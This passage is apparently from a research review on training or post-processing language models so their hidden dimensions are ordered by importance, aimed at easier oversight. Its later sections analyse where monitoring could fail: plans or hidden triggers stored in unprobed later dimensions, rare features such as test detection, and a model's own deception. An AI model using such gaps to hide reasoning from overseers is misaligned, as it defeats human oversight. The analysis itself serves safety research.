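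The 5 percent figure is a percentage of the loss, not of perplexity. At a loss of about 3.5 nats, 5 percent is roughly 0.17 nats, which raises perplexity by about 18 percent. ShellElastic's entire gap, including prefix losses, is 1.0 to 1.9 percent of the loss.

Block size probably explains much of this difference. Jin and colleagues trained a version of StairFormer, the design with equal blocks, on the same data and with the same number of widths as ShellElastic. Its first block had 208 of 1,040 dimensions, while ShellElastic's had 512 of 1,024. At full width, with about as many parameters as ShellElastic, it had a loss of roughly 3.295. That was 0.104 nats above the ordinary model, about twice ShellElastic's gap of 0.049. The two designs also differ in normalization and readouts, but when Jin and colleagues changed those in ShellElastic, the average loss moved by at most 0.007.

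The smaller loss of capability comes from leaving a large block at the front unranked, which is awkward for oversight because an overseer would most want a ranking there. Nobody has measured how much capability a language model would lose if its single dimensions were ordered. The closest case is Zaccone and colleagues' twelve equal blocks, which suggest that the loss grows as the order gets finer. Their theorem for linear networks shows that the zeros need not reduce capability in principle, so the 5 percent must come from the nonlinear layers or from the difficulty of training.

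They found further evidence for this when they trained all twelve widths together on budgets from 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. As the budget grew, the loss of the largest widths approached that of dense models that had the same number of parameters but were trained on only 2.5 billion tokens.

Godey and Artzi's 3-billion-parameter suite came much closer to matching ordinary models. Trained on 35 billion tokens, it averaged 53.3 percent on seven benchmarks, against 53.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. Perplexity on held-out text stayed within 1.4 percent of the ordinary models' at every size. On text from other sources it was slightly better, mainly because of scientific papers. The gap was clearer in the 200-million-parameter suite, where the largest model had a perplexity of 15.62, against 15.21 for its ordinary counterpart, a difference of about 0.027 nats. The middle model in that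 suite beat its separately trained counterpart, 18.43 to 18.87, which suggests that weighting the three losses equally helped the middle model and hurt the largest. Reweighting the losses during the last 1,000 steps removed about 15 percent of the remaining gap.

These suites lose little capability because they order layers rather than dimensions, which is a weaker constraint and requires no blocks of zeros. Their near-parity shows that one network can contain three good models, but it provides little evidence about how much capability a model loses when its dimensions are ranked.

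Wang and colleagues ordered dimensions at three layers of their search encoder, m3BERT, without restricting the weights. They compared m3BERT with separate models, each pretrained for one width at layer 4. After fine-tuning all the models for retrieval, they measured the percentage of relevant documents that appeared among the top 100 results.

| Dataset | 32 dimensions, separate | 32 dimensions, ordered | 768 dimensions, separate | 768 dimensions, ordered |
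|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing clicks | 57.19 | 57.53 | 65.55 | 65.44 |
| MS MARCO | 50.08 | 51.55 | 63.91 | 63.28 |
| Natural Questions | 81.17 | 83.74 | 91.80 | 91.32 |
| TREC-COVID | 76.07 | 79.23 | 88.07 | 87.36 |

The ordered model lost between 0.1 and 0.7 points at full width and gained between 0.3 and 3.2 points at 32 dimensions. It was already slightly behind at 128 dimensions on three of the four datasets. It gained at 32 even though the separate model was optimized for that width alone. Perhaps the training losses at larger widths helped the shared layers learn features that the short prefix could use. But a fine-tuned retrieval score is a rough measure of the capability lost in pretraining, and the comparison covers only the fourth of twelve layers.

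| Test | What the order covers | Smallest prefix | Result at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, ShellElastic | dimensions at every layer, five widths | half the width | loss 1.0 to 1.9% higher |
| Jin and colleagues, StairFormer | dimensions at every layer, five widths | a fifth of the width | loss about 3.3% higher |
| Zaccone and colleagues, GPT-2 | dimensions at every layer, twelve widths | a twelfth of the width | loss about 5% higher, without prefix losses |
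| Godey and Artzi, 3-billion-parameter suite | groups of layers, three sizes | first 24 of 39 layers | accuracy 0.2 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, m3BERT | dimensions at three layers, four widths | 32 of 768 dimensions | recall 0.1 to 0.7 points lower at layer 4 |

Whether ordering helps or hurts can depend on the baseline. Jin and colleagues also trained five ordinary models within the step budget of one ShellElastic run, so each got about a fifth of the steps. At the 1.69-billion scale, the largest of these reached a loss of 2.924, well behind the ordered model's 2.796. A company that planned to release five sizes anyway could reasonably count the order as a benefit. Godey and Artzi likewise report using 36 percent less training compute than for three separate models. A company that wants only the largest model gets no such benefit, and the first table shows how much capability it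 gives up.

### Training every width or sampling one

Nested dropout trains on one random prefix at a time. Jin and colleagues tested a close equivalent in the smallest ShellElastic, drawing one of the five widths at random for each training step, and compared it with three other rules:

| Widths trained at each step | Loss at smallest width | Loss at full width | Average over five widths |
|---|---|---|---|
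| All five | 3.409 | 3.240 | 3.309 |
| Smallest, full and one other | 3.402 | 3.240 | 3.321 |
| Full and one other | 3.494 | 3.240 | 3.356 |
| One at random | 3.431 | 3.336 | 3.368 |

Sampling a single width raised the loss at full width by 0.095 nats, about twice the gap between ShellElastic and an ordinary model. An ordinary model half the size, with about 137 million parameters, would have done as well. The loss probably rose because the last block of dimensions is trained only when the full width is drawn, which happened in about 5,000 of the 25,000 steps. The geometric distribution that Rippel and colleagues used for nested dropout would draw the full width far less often.

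In the table, every rule that included the full width at each step reached the same full-width loss, regardless of how it treated the other widths. A developer who prefers nested dropout could therefore remedy the problem by adding the ordinary full-width loss to every step, as one of the depth-ordered models already does. The extra compute is negligible in a block-triangular network but not in a dense one.

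Jin and colleagues also trained a slimmable network, which has dense weights, by sampling one width per step. It scored 3.290 at full width, while ShellElastic did worse under the same sampling rule, at 3.336. ShellElastic did better in the main comparison because it was practical to train all its widths at once. A dense model trained at full width on every step might beat both, but its hidden states at different widths would no longer agree.

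Ordinary dropout has also performed poorly in modern pretraining. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates, including zero. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did best on tests of grammar and question answering, but their advantage on a test of logical inference was marginal. Higher dropout rates did more harm.

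Their explanation is that dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, and a model that sees each piece of text only once hardly overfits. Nested dropout has a different purpose, so the study doesn't test it directly. But both methods leave part of the network unused on many examples, and in large-scale pretraining there is little overfitting for either to prevent.

If a developer uses truncation to impose the order early in training and then turns it off, the model might not fully recover. Liu and colleagues applied ordinary dropout during only the first 35 percent of training, and those models still ended up worse than models trained without it. No one appears to have checked whether early truncation has a similar effect.

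The study also found that models trained without dropout were easier to edit with one of two methods for changing stored facts. Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages a network to keep several copies of the same fact. If truncation had a similar effect, an overseer who found a fact in the first dimensions couldn't rule out another copy in the later ones.

### How far these results are from frontier models

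The largest model with ordered dimensions and a matched ordinary baseline has 1.7 billion parameters. Godey and Artzi note that developers now build models with around a trillion, some 600 times as many. Training data differ by a similar factor. The ShellElastic runs used at most 52 billion tokens, and Zaccone and colleagues' main runs used about 30 billion. Zaccone and colleagues point out that a published recipe for a model of about the same size as theirs uses 11 trillion, roughly 367 times as many. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens would take more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest ShellElastic run. The compute gap is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which neither team has tested.

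The fall from 0.055 to 0.029 nats might reflect the largest model's proportions or its training data, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the penalty for ordering the dimensions disappears with scale. The two larger ShellElastic models are both 2,048 dimensions wide, but the bigger one has four times as many feed-forward neurons and was trained on twice as much text.

To match the parameter counts, Jin and colleagues also changed the baseline's shape, giving the largest ordinary models feed-forward layers 7.25 times as wide as the residual stream, up from 2.75 times at the middle scale. If that shape is inefficient, the comparison makes the ordered model look better than it is. Measured in parameters, the loss of capability was also about the same at the largest scale (20 percent) as at the smallest (22 percent).

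Longer training could increase or reduce the capability lost to ordering. The full-width ShellElastic models were trained on between 23 and 31 tokens per parameter, while the 11-trillion-token recipe trains a small model on thousands. A model trained that long makes fuller use of its weights, so the missing connections might hurt performance more. But Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent can take a long time to reach ordered solutions, which extra training would help with. A useful next experiment would keep the proportions of both models fixed, vary only their size, and train each pair well past 30 tokens per parameter.

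## Could the order be added after training instead?

A developer who wants ordered hidden states may not need to change pretraining. A finished model's hidden states are lists of numbers, and statisticians have long worked on sorting such data by importance. The simplest methods don't change the model's weights, so they don't reduce its capability, whereas the ordered models that Jin and colleagues trained needed roughly 25 to 50 percent more compute to match ordinary ones. Other methods build an ordered dictionary alongside the model, or train the model for a while longer so that its most important parts can work by themselves.

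### Rotating the hidden states

To apply PCA to a layer, a researcher runs the model on a large sample of text, records the hidden states h, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix C. With the principal directions, in order, as the columns of Q, each hidden state gets new coordinates

z = Qᵀ(h − μ).

This loses no information, because h = Qz + μ. It also ranks single dimensions, whereas the block-triangular language models rank three to twelve blocks. Every layer can have its own Q, since only the reader uses the new coordinates.

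In a linear autoencoder, ordered training has no advantage over applying PCA after training, because nested dropout and PCA find the same axes. Any advantage of ordering a language model's dimensions during pretraining must therefore come from the model's nonlinear layers or from the difference between a dimension's variance and its importance.

That gap can be partly fixed after training. A researcher can apply PCA to H^½h instead of the hidden state h, where the matrix H measures how sharply the model's output changes with small changes in h, as in Thrash and colleagues' pruning method. This changes the covariance from C to H^½CH^½, so a direction ranks high only if the hidden states vary along it and the output depends on it. The ranking is still an estimate, because H describes the effect of small changes, averaged over text, and deleting a direction is often a large change.

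A harder problem is that sorting can't make information more concentrated than it already is in the model. When Thrash and colleagues removed 30 percent of Llama 3.2's dimensions, its loss rose by about 0.9 nats, even with the help of H. The smallest ShellElastic model's loss rose by only 0.17 nats when it ran at half its width, because it had been trained to do so. The two models differ greatly in size and training, so this is a loose comparison. But it suggests that an overseer of an ordinary model would have to read much further down the list of dimensions before the rest became unimportant.

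PCA has had mixed results on text embeddings too. *Matryoshka-Adaptor* (Yoon, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applied it to embeddings from two OpenAI models and tested how well the shortened vectors retrieved documents. PCA did somewhat better than cutting the original embeddings at short lengths, but worse at longer ones. The original embeddings already had Matryoshka training. Rotation alone preserves every similarity at full length, so some of the damage may come from subtracting the mean, which changes the angles between vectors.

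Their own method trains a small network f on the finished embeddings. It replaces each embedding e with ê = e + f(e), and its main loss adds up

|sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) − sim(êᵢ[1:m], êⱼ[1:m])|

over pairs of documents and several lengths m, where sim is cosine similarity and [1:m] keeps the first m dimensions. Short vectors thus learn to reproduce the similarities of the full ones. The method needs no access to the embedding model itself. It roughly halved the length needed for the same retrieval performance, or cut it about sixfold when the team also trained on pairs of queries and relevant documents. The adaptor can bend the space as well as rotate it, so it can concentrate information in a way that PCA can't. The price is that its output is a new vector, fitted to one collection of documents, which the original model never uses.

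### Recovering ordered features from one representation

*Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* makes a more ambitious argument for ordering afterwards. It concerns networks that learn which things belong together, such as two altered copies of the same photograph. For two such views a and a′, let

k(a, a′) = P(a, a′) / (P(a)P(a′)),

which is how often the two occur as a pair, relative to random pairing. This function has an expansion much like a matrix's:

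k(a, a′) = λ₁ψ₁(a)ψ₁(a′) + λ₂ψ₂(a)ψ₂(a′) + …,

with the largest eigenvalue λ first. Several common training objectives lead a network with d outputs to features that span the same space as the first d eigenfunctions ψ, but in arbitrary coordinates. The ordinary linear autoencoder has the same ambiguity.

The Rayleigh–Ritz method, a classical way of computing eigenvectors, removes it without retraining:

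1. Transform the d features so that each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero.
2. Over many pairs of views, average the product of feature i on one view and feature j on the other, and put the results in a d × d matrix B.
3. Use the eigenvectors of B to recombine the features, largest eigenvalue first.

For example, suppose there are two features, and B has 0.7 on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. Each feature alone carries over from one view to the other at 0.7. But their sum, scaled to a mean square of 1, carries over at 0.9, and their difference at 0.5. So the sum comes first, although the two original features were tied.

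The team tested this on ResNet-18, a small image network with 512 output dimensions, using two training objectives and two ten-class photo datasets. In three of the four combinations, probes on the recombined features, cut to between 4 and 256 dimensions, were at least as accurate as probes on networks trained separately at each width. A network trained with nested losses did equally well. The paper's appendix therefore describes the method as "potentially alleviating the need" for Matryoshka training.

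In the fourth combination, the order found after training did notably worse than both alternatives. That network had rescaled every output to unit length during training, which left many eigenvalues close together. The rescaling also broke the theorem's assumption that the features span exactly the space of the top d eigenfunctions. The theorem also assumes that no two eigenvalues are equal.

Neither assumption is safe for a language model. Next-token prediction provides natural pairs, each made up of a text and the token that follows it. But the usual loss uses an inner product to fit the logarithm of a probability, not the ratio k itself, and only the final hidden state enters that product. A middle layer's hidden state isn't trained to match anything directly. The method could still produce a useful order there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

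### Splitting and absorption in dictionaries

The rotations above keep the number of dimensions fixed, so they don't reduce superposition. The first principal direction may mix unrelated concepts as much as any other. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, and some researchers have also tried to order the autoencoders' dictionaries.

Ordinary SAEs have a flaw that makes such an order harder to trust. Suppose the hidden state for the name "Lily" is a sum f + l, where f is a direction common to all female names and l is specific to Lily. Describing it takes two active features if the dictionary has separate features for f and l, but only one if it has a single feature for f + l. Training favors using fewer active features, so the dictionary learns the combined feature and the general feature for female names stops firing on "Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption.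 Someone who saw the general feature fire on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" would call it a feature for female names and have no reason to suspect a gap. In feature splitting, the general feature disappears, leaving for instance separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* documents the Lily case in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired consistently on female words. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. Larger SAEs make the problem worse because they have more features available for special cases.

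A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors for several prefixes of the dictionary:

L = Σ_{m ∈ M} ‖x − (b + W₁:ₘ f(x)₁:ₘ)‖² + α L_aux.

Here x is the hidden state, f(x)₁:ₘ holds the activations of the first m features, W₁:ₘ holds their directions, b is a constant, and the last term keeps features from falling out of use. If the special feature for "Lily" lies outside the first prefix, that prefix has to reconstruct "Lily" using the general feature. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a female-names feature without gaps and a separate feature for Lily.

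### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main test used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The dictionary had 65,536 features, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The comparison was with BatchTopK, a standard SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

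| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the hidden states explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to detect a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |

The absorption rate measures how often the SAE's general feature for a word's first letter fails to fire and a feature for that particular word fires instead. To measure it, the team first trained probes to find the direction for each letter in the hidden states. The test is narrow, but the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large enough to take seriously.

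On other measures the advantage was smaller or absent. In 35 classification tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, single Matryoshka features made better classifiers than single BatchTopK features at every sparsity, but they beat all the other designs only when few features were active. When a language model wrote explanations of 1,000 features and used them to predict when each feature would be active, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs scored about the same. In models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know which features to expect, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the others, and slightly worse when many features were active.

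As in the language models, a finer order made some results worse. Using ten prefixes instead of five reduced absorption a little further but markedly worsened both the interpretability scores and the language model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructed hidden states. Using three improved those predictions but allowed more absorption. Using five also lengthened training by about half, though training an SAE takes far less compute than pretraining.

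### Feature hedging

The loss on short prefixes can also distort general features in the opposite way. A short dictionary doesn't have a feature for every concept, so when two concepts often occur together, the best single feature is a blend of them. This is known as feature hedging.

Suppose concept a is rare, b occurs in half the cases where a does and never without it, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. When a occurs, the hidden state is equally likely to be a or a + b. A first feature that points along a cannot represent b, so its average squared error in these cases is 0.5. The best single direction is proportional to a + 0.62b, which lowers the error to about 0.19. Minimizing the loss on the first feature alone would therefore produce this blend instead of a.

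Absorption makes the general feature fire too rarely, whereas hedging makes it respond to something extra. For example, the general feature for female names might be biased towards the most common names. When every prefix has equal weight, the loss on the full dictionary discourages this blending but doesn't necessarily remove it. Ordered pretraining would have the same problem, because a short prefix of a hidden state also has too little room for every concept. The first dimensions would probably blend concepts that occur together, as principal components do.

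### Ranking single features

Matryoshka SAEs don't rank the features within a group, just as Matryoshka embeddings don't rank the dimensions within a block. Wang and colleagues' Ordered SAE makes every feature its own group. For each hidden state, they keep the m largest activations and set the rest to zero, then measure the reconstruction error using only the features up to a cut-off ℓ. The loss is the average of that error over all cut-offs, weighted by a chosen distribution. They compute this average directly, whereas Rippel and colleagues sampled one cut-off at a time.

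They prove that this recovers the true features in order when the data are exact sums of a few features, no other dictionary could describe the data as sparsely, and all activations are positive. The theorem orders features by how often they occur, which seems to need a further condition. Squared error also depends on how large the activations are, so a rare feature with very large activations could reduce the error more than a common one.

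In their tests on real models, Wang and colleagues asked whether two SAEs trained from different random seeds would agree. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other and computed two scores. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the matched features. Orderedness is the rank correlation between their positions,

1 − 6 Σ_j (j − μ(j))² / (K(K² − 1)),

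where K is the number of features and μ(j) is the position of feature j's match. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, Ordered SAEs had an orderedness close to 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes. Ordered SAEs were less stable on average than the Matryoshka versions. Only their early features were more stable, and their advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the team compared models at similar loss rather than after equal training. This tradeoff is reasonable for an overseer who reads the features in order, starting with the first.

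The team also trained pairs of Ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, using different text but the same random seed, and orderedness was almost 1. The team suspects this is partly because the late features had hardly moved from their starting values, and comparisons with the untrained dictionaries support this explanation. Agreement on the order of late features may therefore reflect the shared seed more than the language model.

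### Sorting an ordinary dictionary

Researchers can also order an SAE's features without training them for it. Each feature's activation depends only on the hidden state and that feature's own weights, so rearranging the features doesn't change any reconstruction. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted the features of ordinary SAEs by mean squared activation and kept only the first ones. Mean squared activation fell steeply, roughly as one over the rank in the middle of the range and faster at the end. A few features therefore account for much of the total squared activation, although the SAEs weren't trained to concentrate it that way.

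Peter and Søgaard compared SAEs sorted after training with Matryoshka SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of up to 65,536 features. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the hidden states better at every dictionary length, but sorting did well given how little compute it takes. The first 16,384 features of a sorted large SAE beat an ordinary SAE of that size, and a sorted dictionary of 32,768 features, cut to the same length, did better still. Peter and Søgaard attribute the larger dictionary's weaker result to splitting, which spreads a concept's importance over more features as the dictionary grows.

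The ordinary SAEs did better in their interpretability tests. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Its predictions correlated less with the real activations for Matryoshka features than for ordinary ones. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation was 0.74 for the innermost features and 0.57 for the outermost, so the features an overseer would read first were the easiest to explain.

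They conclude from this that pruned ordinary SAEs are more interpretable. They didn't score the pruned dictionaries separately, reasoning that sorting doesn't change the features. That is true of each feature, but pruning changes which features are averaged. Their result also conflicts with the roughly equal scores at layer 12, where the SAEs were trained on ten times as much data, used a different sparsity rule and were scored by a different judge. It remains unsettled whether the nested loss makes features harder to explain.

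All these dictionaries rank features by how much they help to reconstruct the hidden state. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) use a ranking that is closer to importance for the training loss. At each token, they multiply a feature's activation by the slope of the next-token loss along that feature's direction. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were removed. They score each feature by the 99th percentile of the product's absolute value over many tokens, so a feature that matters greatly on a few percent of tokens can outrank one that matters slightly on all of them.

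They then keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90 percent of the total score among the innermost features, freeze the directions those features detect, and retrain everything else. After seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two rounds, few enough that a person could read their explanations in a day. As a check, the team froze 197 random directions instead, and the SAE almost stopped using them during training.

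But the 197 features are not a complete list of what matters. The 90 percent refers to the innermost features' estimated effects, not to the language model's loss, and the final list includes only features that survived two rounds. Freezing the directions also makes it easier for old features to survive. When the team built new SAEs around this core, absorption improved, but the automated interpretability score fell sharply when few features were active.

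### Nested sub-models from a finished model

Some developers go further and change the finished model. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, started with an Nvidia reasoning model of 12 billion parameters that combines attention with Mamba layers. They ranked each dimension i of the residual stream by

Σ |LN(X)ᵢ|,

the total size of its normalized values over a sample of text. They ranked attention heads, Mamba heads and feed-forward neurons in similar ways. For layers, they removed one at a time and measured how far the model's output scores moved.

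Except for the ranking of layers, these scores measure activity, which, like variance, is not the same as importance. For instance, an outlier channel that rescales the others might look small after normalization even though the model depends on it. Sorting also only renumbers the dimensions, so concentrating a feature that is spread across many of them requires further training.

Each training example therefore runs through the model at one of three sizes, and the model learns to imitate a frozen copy of the original. A small auxiliary network, the router, chooses how many dimensions, heads, neurons and layers each size keeps, always taking the highest-ranked first. After 110 billion tokens, the trained model contained working models with 9 and 6 billion parameters, which the team reports are at least as accurate as the best alternatives of their size. The team also reports using 360 times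 fewer tokens than pretraining both smaller models from scratch. That implies about 20 trillion tokens for each, so the procedure used about half a percent of the tokens needed to pretrain one of them.

When the team moved to long texts and still trained the three sizes equally often, the smaller models improved but the full model got worse. They corrected this by training the full size more often. Sampling the widths equally often had also hurt ShellElastic's full width.

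In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi and colleagues extended the method to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They score each expert by the average size of its output over the tokens it processes, weighted by how much weight the model's router gives it. Training on 160 billion tokens produced nested models with 23 and 12 billion parameters. They report that these match or beat independently trained models of comparable size. Using a small nested model for the lengthy reasoning and the large one to write the answer raised accuracy by up to 16 percent and cut response time by a factor of up to 1.9.

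This nested model is more than fifteen times the size of the largest ordered model pretrained with a matched baseline, and it uses an architecture that the block-triangular designs have yet to handle. If a developer only wants smaller models inside a larger one, adding them after training looks like the better choice. The gain for an overseer is modest because the model has only three sizes, which leaves most dimensions unranked against their neighbours. The weights are also dense, so a sub-model's hidden states aren't prefixes of the full model's.

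### An order that the model computes with

Neither elastic method tries to stop later dimensions from affecting earlier ones, and PCA can't prevent this. Layer 13 can still compute its first fifty principal coordinates from any part of layer 12's hidden state, so an overseer would have the same trouble tracing where information came from as with m3BERT.

In general, no single rotation makes all of a finished transformer's weights block-triangular, so a developer would have to train the zeros into the weights. For one large square matrix, such a rotation always exists. In two dimensions, it has to place the second axis along one of the matrix's eigenvectors, so that the second dimension no longer affects the first. A matrix with different eigenvectors would need a different rotation. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of components that read from the residual stream and write back to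 it, and the same rotation would have to work for all of them.

SAEs have a different limitation, which is that they reconstruct hidden states incompletely. At 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE left 30 percent of the variance in Gemma's hidden states unexplained. The language model still uses that remainder, but the dictionary's order doesn't cover it, so a concept could influence the output without having a feature at any rank. More active features shrink the remainder but make each description longer.

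A block-triangular model avoids both problems at the boundary between blocks. Because of prefix invariance, anything an overseer finds in the first block was computed entirely within that block.

An overseer could also combine the two approaches. The dimensions within a block are still free to rotate, so the overseer could apply PCA inside the first 512 dimensions of a ShellElastic model, or train an SAE on that block alone. Pretraining would then need extra compute only to set the boundaries between blocks, and ranking the dimensions inside each block afterwards would take little compute.

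## Would the first dimensions show an overseer what matters for safety?

In a block-triangular language model, later dimensions can't affect earlier ones. An overseer could fit probes to the first block, read the model's prediction at each width, and look closely at the cases where those predictions differ. The results would reflect the model's actual computation, since it computes the first block without using later dimensions. But training put the first dimensions there because they lower the average loss, which doesn't measure safety.

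### Reading an ordered model

Probing the first block before the rest would save little computing time, but it might require fewer labelled examples, since a smaller probe has fewer weights to fit. That would be useful because examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce. Comparing probes at different widths would also help show where information is stored. If a probe for malware requests is right 95 percent of the time on the first block and no better on the whole state, monitoring the first block is enough. If its accuracy rises from 55 percent on the first block to 90 percent on the whole state, a monitor has to read the later dimensions too.

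The first block is also a complete small model, with about 119 million of the 285 million parameters in Jin and colleagues' smallest ShellElastic family. Researchers often study a small model in the hope that their findings will hold for a larger one. Here, such findings hold exactly for the part the models share, because a mechanism in the small model runs with the same numbers inside the large one.

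The predictions at each width would show what the tail adds. Suppose a model with one shared readout, which adds up a contribution from each block, receives a dangerous request. Only two next words are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply. The first block gives them scores of 2 and 1, which makes refusal 73 percent likely. The second block adds −0.5 and 2, so the totals are 1.5 and 3, and the probability of refusal falls to 18 percent. An overseer would then know that the tail had made compliance more likely than refusal, and could look there for the reason.

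In ShellElastic, each width has its own readout, so two predictions can differ partly because their readouts differ, which makes this comparison less clean. When Jin and colleagues used one readout for all widths instead, the average loss rose by only 0.006 nats, which seems a small increase to accept for a clearer signal.

### What the tail can still change

The tail can't alter the prefix while the model processes a given text, but it affects which word comes next. Once the full model has produced a word, that word becomes input to the first block like any other. In the example above, if the model begins to comply, the first block's input then includes the start of a compliant response. The first block's later hidden states therefore depend on the tail's earlier contributions, but only through the words produced.

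An overseer can see the words a model writes, and each one carries limited information. With the 49,152-token vocabulary that Godey and Artzi used, a token carries at most about 15.6 bits. But seeing a word doesn't necessarily show the overseer why the model produced it.

The tail can also carry information across a long text without that information entering the prefix or appearing in the output, because attention heads in later blocks can read the keys and values that the same heads stored for earlier tokens. A probe on the first block would miss a plan stored in the tail.

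If a probe on the first block reliably detects a dangerous property, the overseer has learned something about the whole model. But the overseer can't rule the property out when the probe detects nothing, because the property may still be in the tail.

### Average loss and rare events

The main objection to reading the first dimensions first is that a dimension's importance to the loss is different from its relevance to safety. Features that are rarely active tend to come late in the order. A feature that is active on 1 token in 100,000 and saves 2 nats each time lowers the average loss by 0.00002 nats. A feature that is active on 1 token in 10 lowers it by fifty times as much, even if it saves only 0.01 nats each time.

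The rare feature might represent a hidden trigger, a request for a particular pathogen, or a sign that someone is testing the model. A developer couldn't tell from the training curve that the model had lost it, because repeated runs of the same ShellElastic model differed by a few thousandths of a nat, more than a hundred times the feature's contribution.

The rare feature would have to be active on 1 token in 2,000 to match the common one. A developer could make it active more often by adding training text in which it is useful, but would need to know about the feature in advance. Scoring features by their effect on the most affected tokens, rather than on average, can help, but can still miss very rare features. The 99th-percentile score that Martin-Linares and Ling used for SAE features would give zero to a feature active on 1 token in 100,000, because the feature has no effect on 99 percent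 of tokens.

Some safety properties are much more common. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack depends partly on its topic, and the experiments on text embeddings suggest that short prefixes preserve broad topics well. A probe on the first block might therefore be enough to screen for many kinds of misuse. It seems less likely to work for the model's own conduct, such as deliberately putting a flaw into a program. Pretraining text includes plenty of stories about liars, which could teach a model to represent a character's deception, but it offers fewer occasions for the model to represent its own deception.

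The first block on its own is a weaker model than the full one, so it needs less oversight. The full model's extra capability comes from the later dimensions. If the full model can plan an attack that the first block alone can't, some of what makes the attack possible lies in those later dimensions, and an overseer who read only the first block would miss it.

### Features with equal roles can take up unequal space

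A feature can matter to the output and still be hard to find because it occupies little of the hidden state. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question required only copying one input, while the hard one required working out whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new data.

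Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each answer explained. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), describes a version in which the easy answer explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent. The first two principal components sorted the inputs almost entirely by the easy answer. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy question right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its performance on the hard question improved only when they kept at least four. Adding more easy questions to the task pushed the hard answer into even lower-ranked components.

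The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. The researchers could flip the hard answer without changing the easy one by pushing the hidden states along the hard feature's direction, and this took a smaller push than for the easy feature.

This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard question before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also be represented in several ways inside a network, which spreads its variance over more directions. In transformers, features tended to take up more variance if the model had to report them earlier in its output or if they had more possible values, and neither had much to do with how much a feature mattered. The bias toward easy features sometimes reversed. In one experiment, an image network with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although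 colour was easier to learn.

These experiments concern variance, while ordered training ranks dimensions by their effect on the loss, so ordered training might correct some of the bias. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, knowing either one lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so an exact ranking by importance would rank the two equally. In practice, the network would probably learn the easy answer first and store it in the first dimension. Further training wouldn't move the hard answer ahead of it, because swapping them wouldn't reduce the loss.

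A ranking by importance would repeat the bias against rare features. Lampinen and colleagues compared equally difficult features that were present in 50 percent and 10 percent of the data. The rarer ones took up less variance, although the networks predicted both almost perfectly. Knowing whether a feature is present removes about 0.33 nats of uncertainty if it appears in 10 percent of the data, about half as much as if it appears in 50 percent. Placing the rare feature later would therefore be correct under an ordered network's own criterion.

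Nested dropout's effect on the balance between easy and hard features is difficult to predict. With ordinary dropout at moderate rates and the Adam optimizer, the small networks eventually favoured the hard feature slightly. Transformers trained on more complex data showed more consistent biases at all dropout rates.

The same bias can distort what a probe learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, if hostile wording and harmful intent went together in a safety probe's training examples, the probe might learn to detect the wording and miss a politely worded harmful request. If the wording were in the prefix and the intent in the tail, a probe on the prefix could detect only the wording.

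Variance can also be a poor guide to importance in a real language model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that a single direction holds at least 90 percent of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2, the eight directions with the most variance changed the output about one-fifth as much as eight random directions. Keeping only the first 32 principal components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. The paper concludes that the model's output depends mostly on hundreds of low-variance directions.

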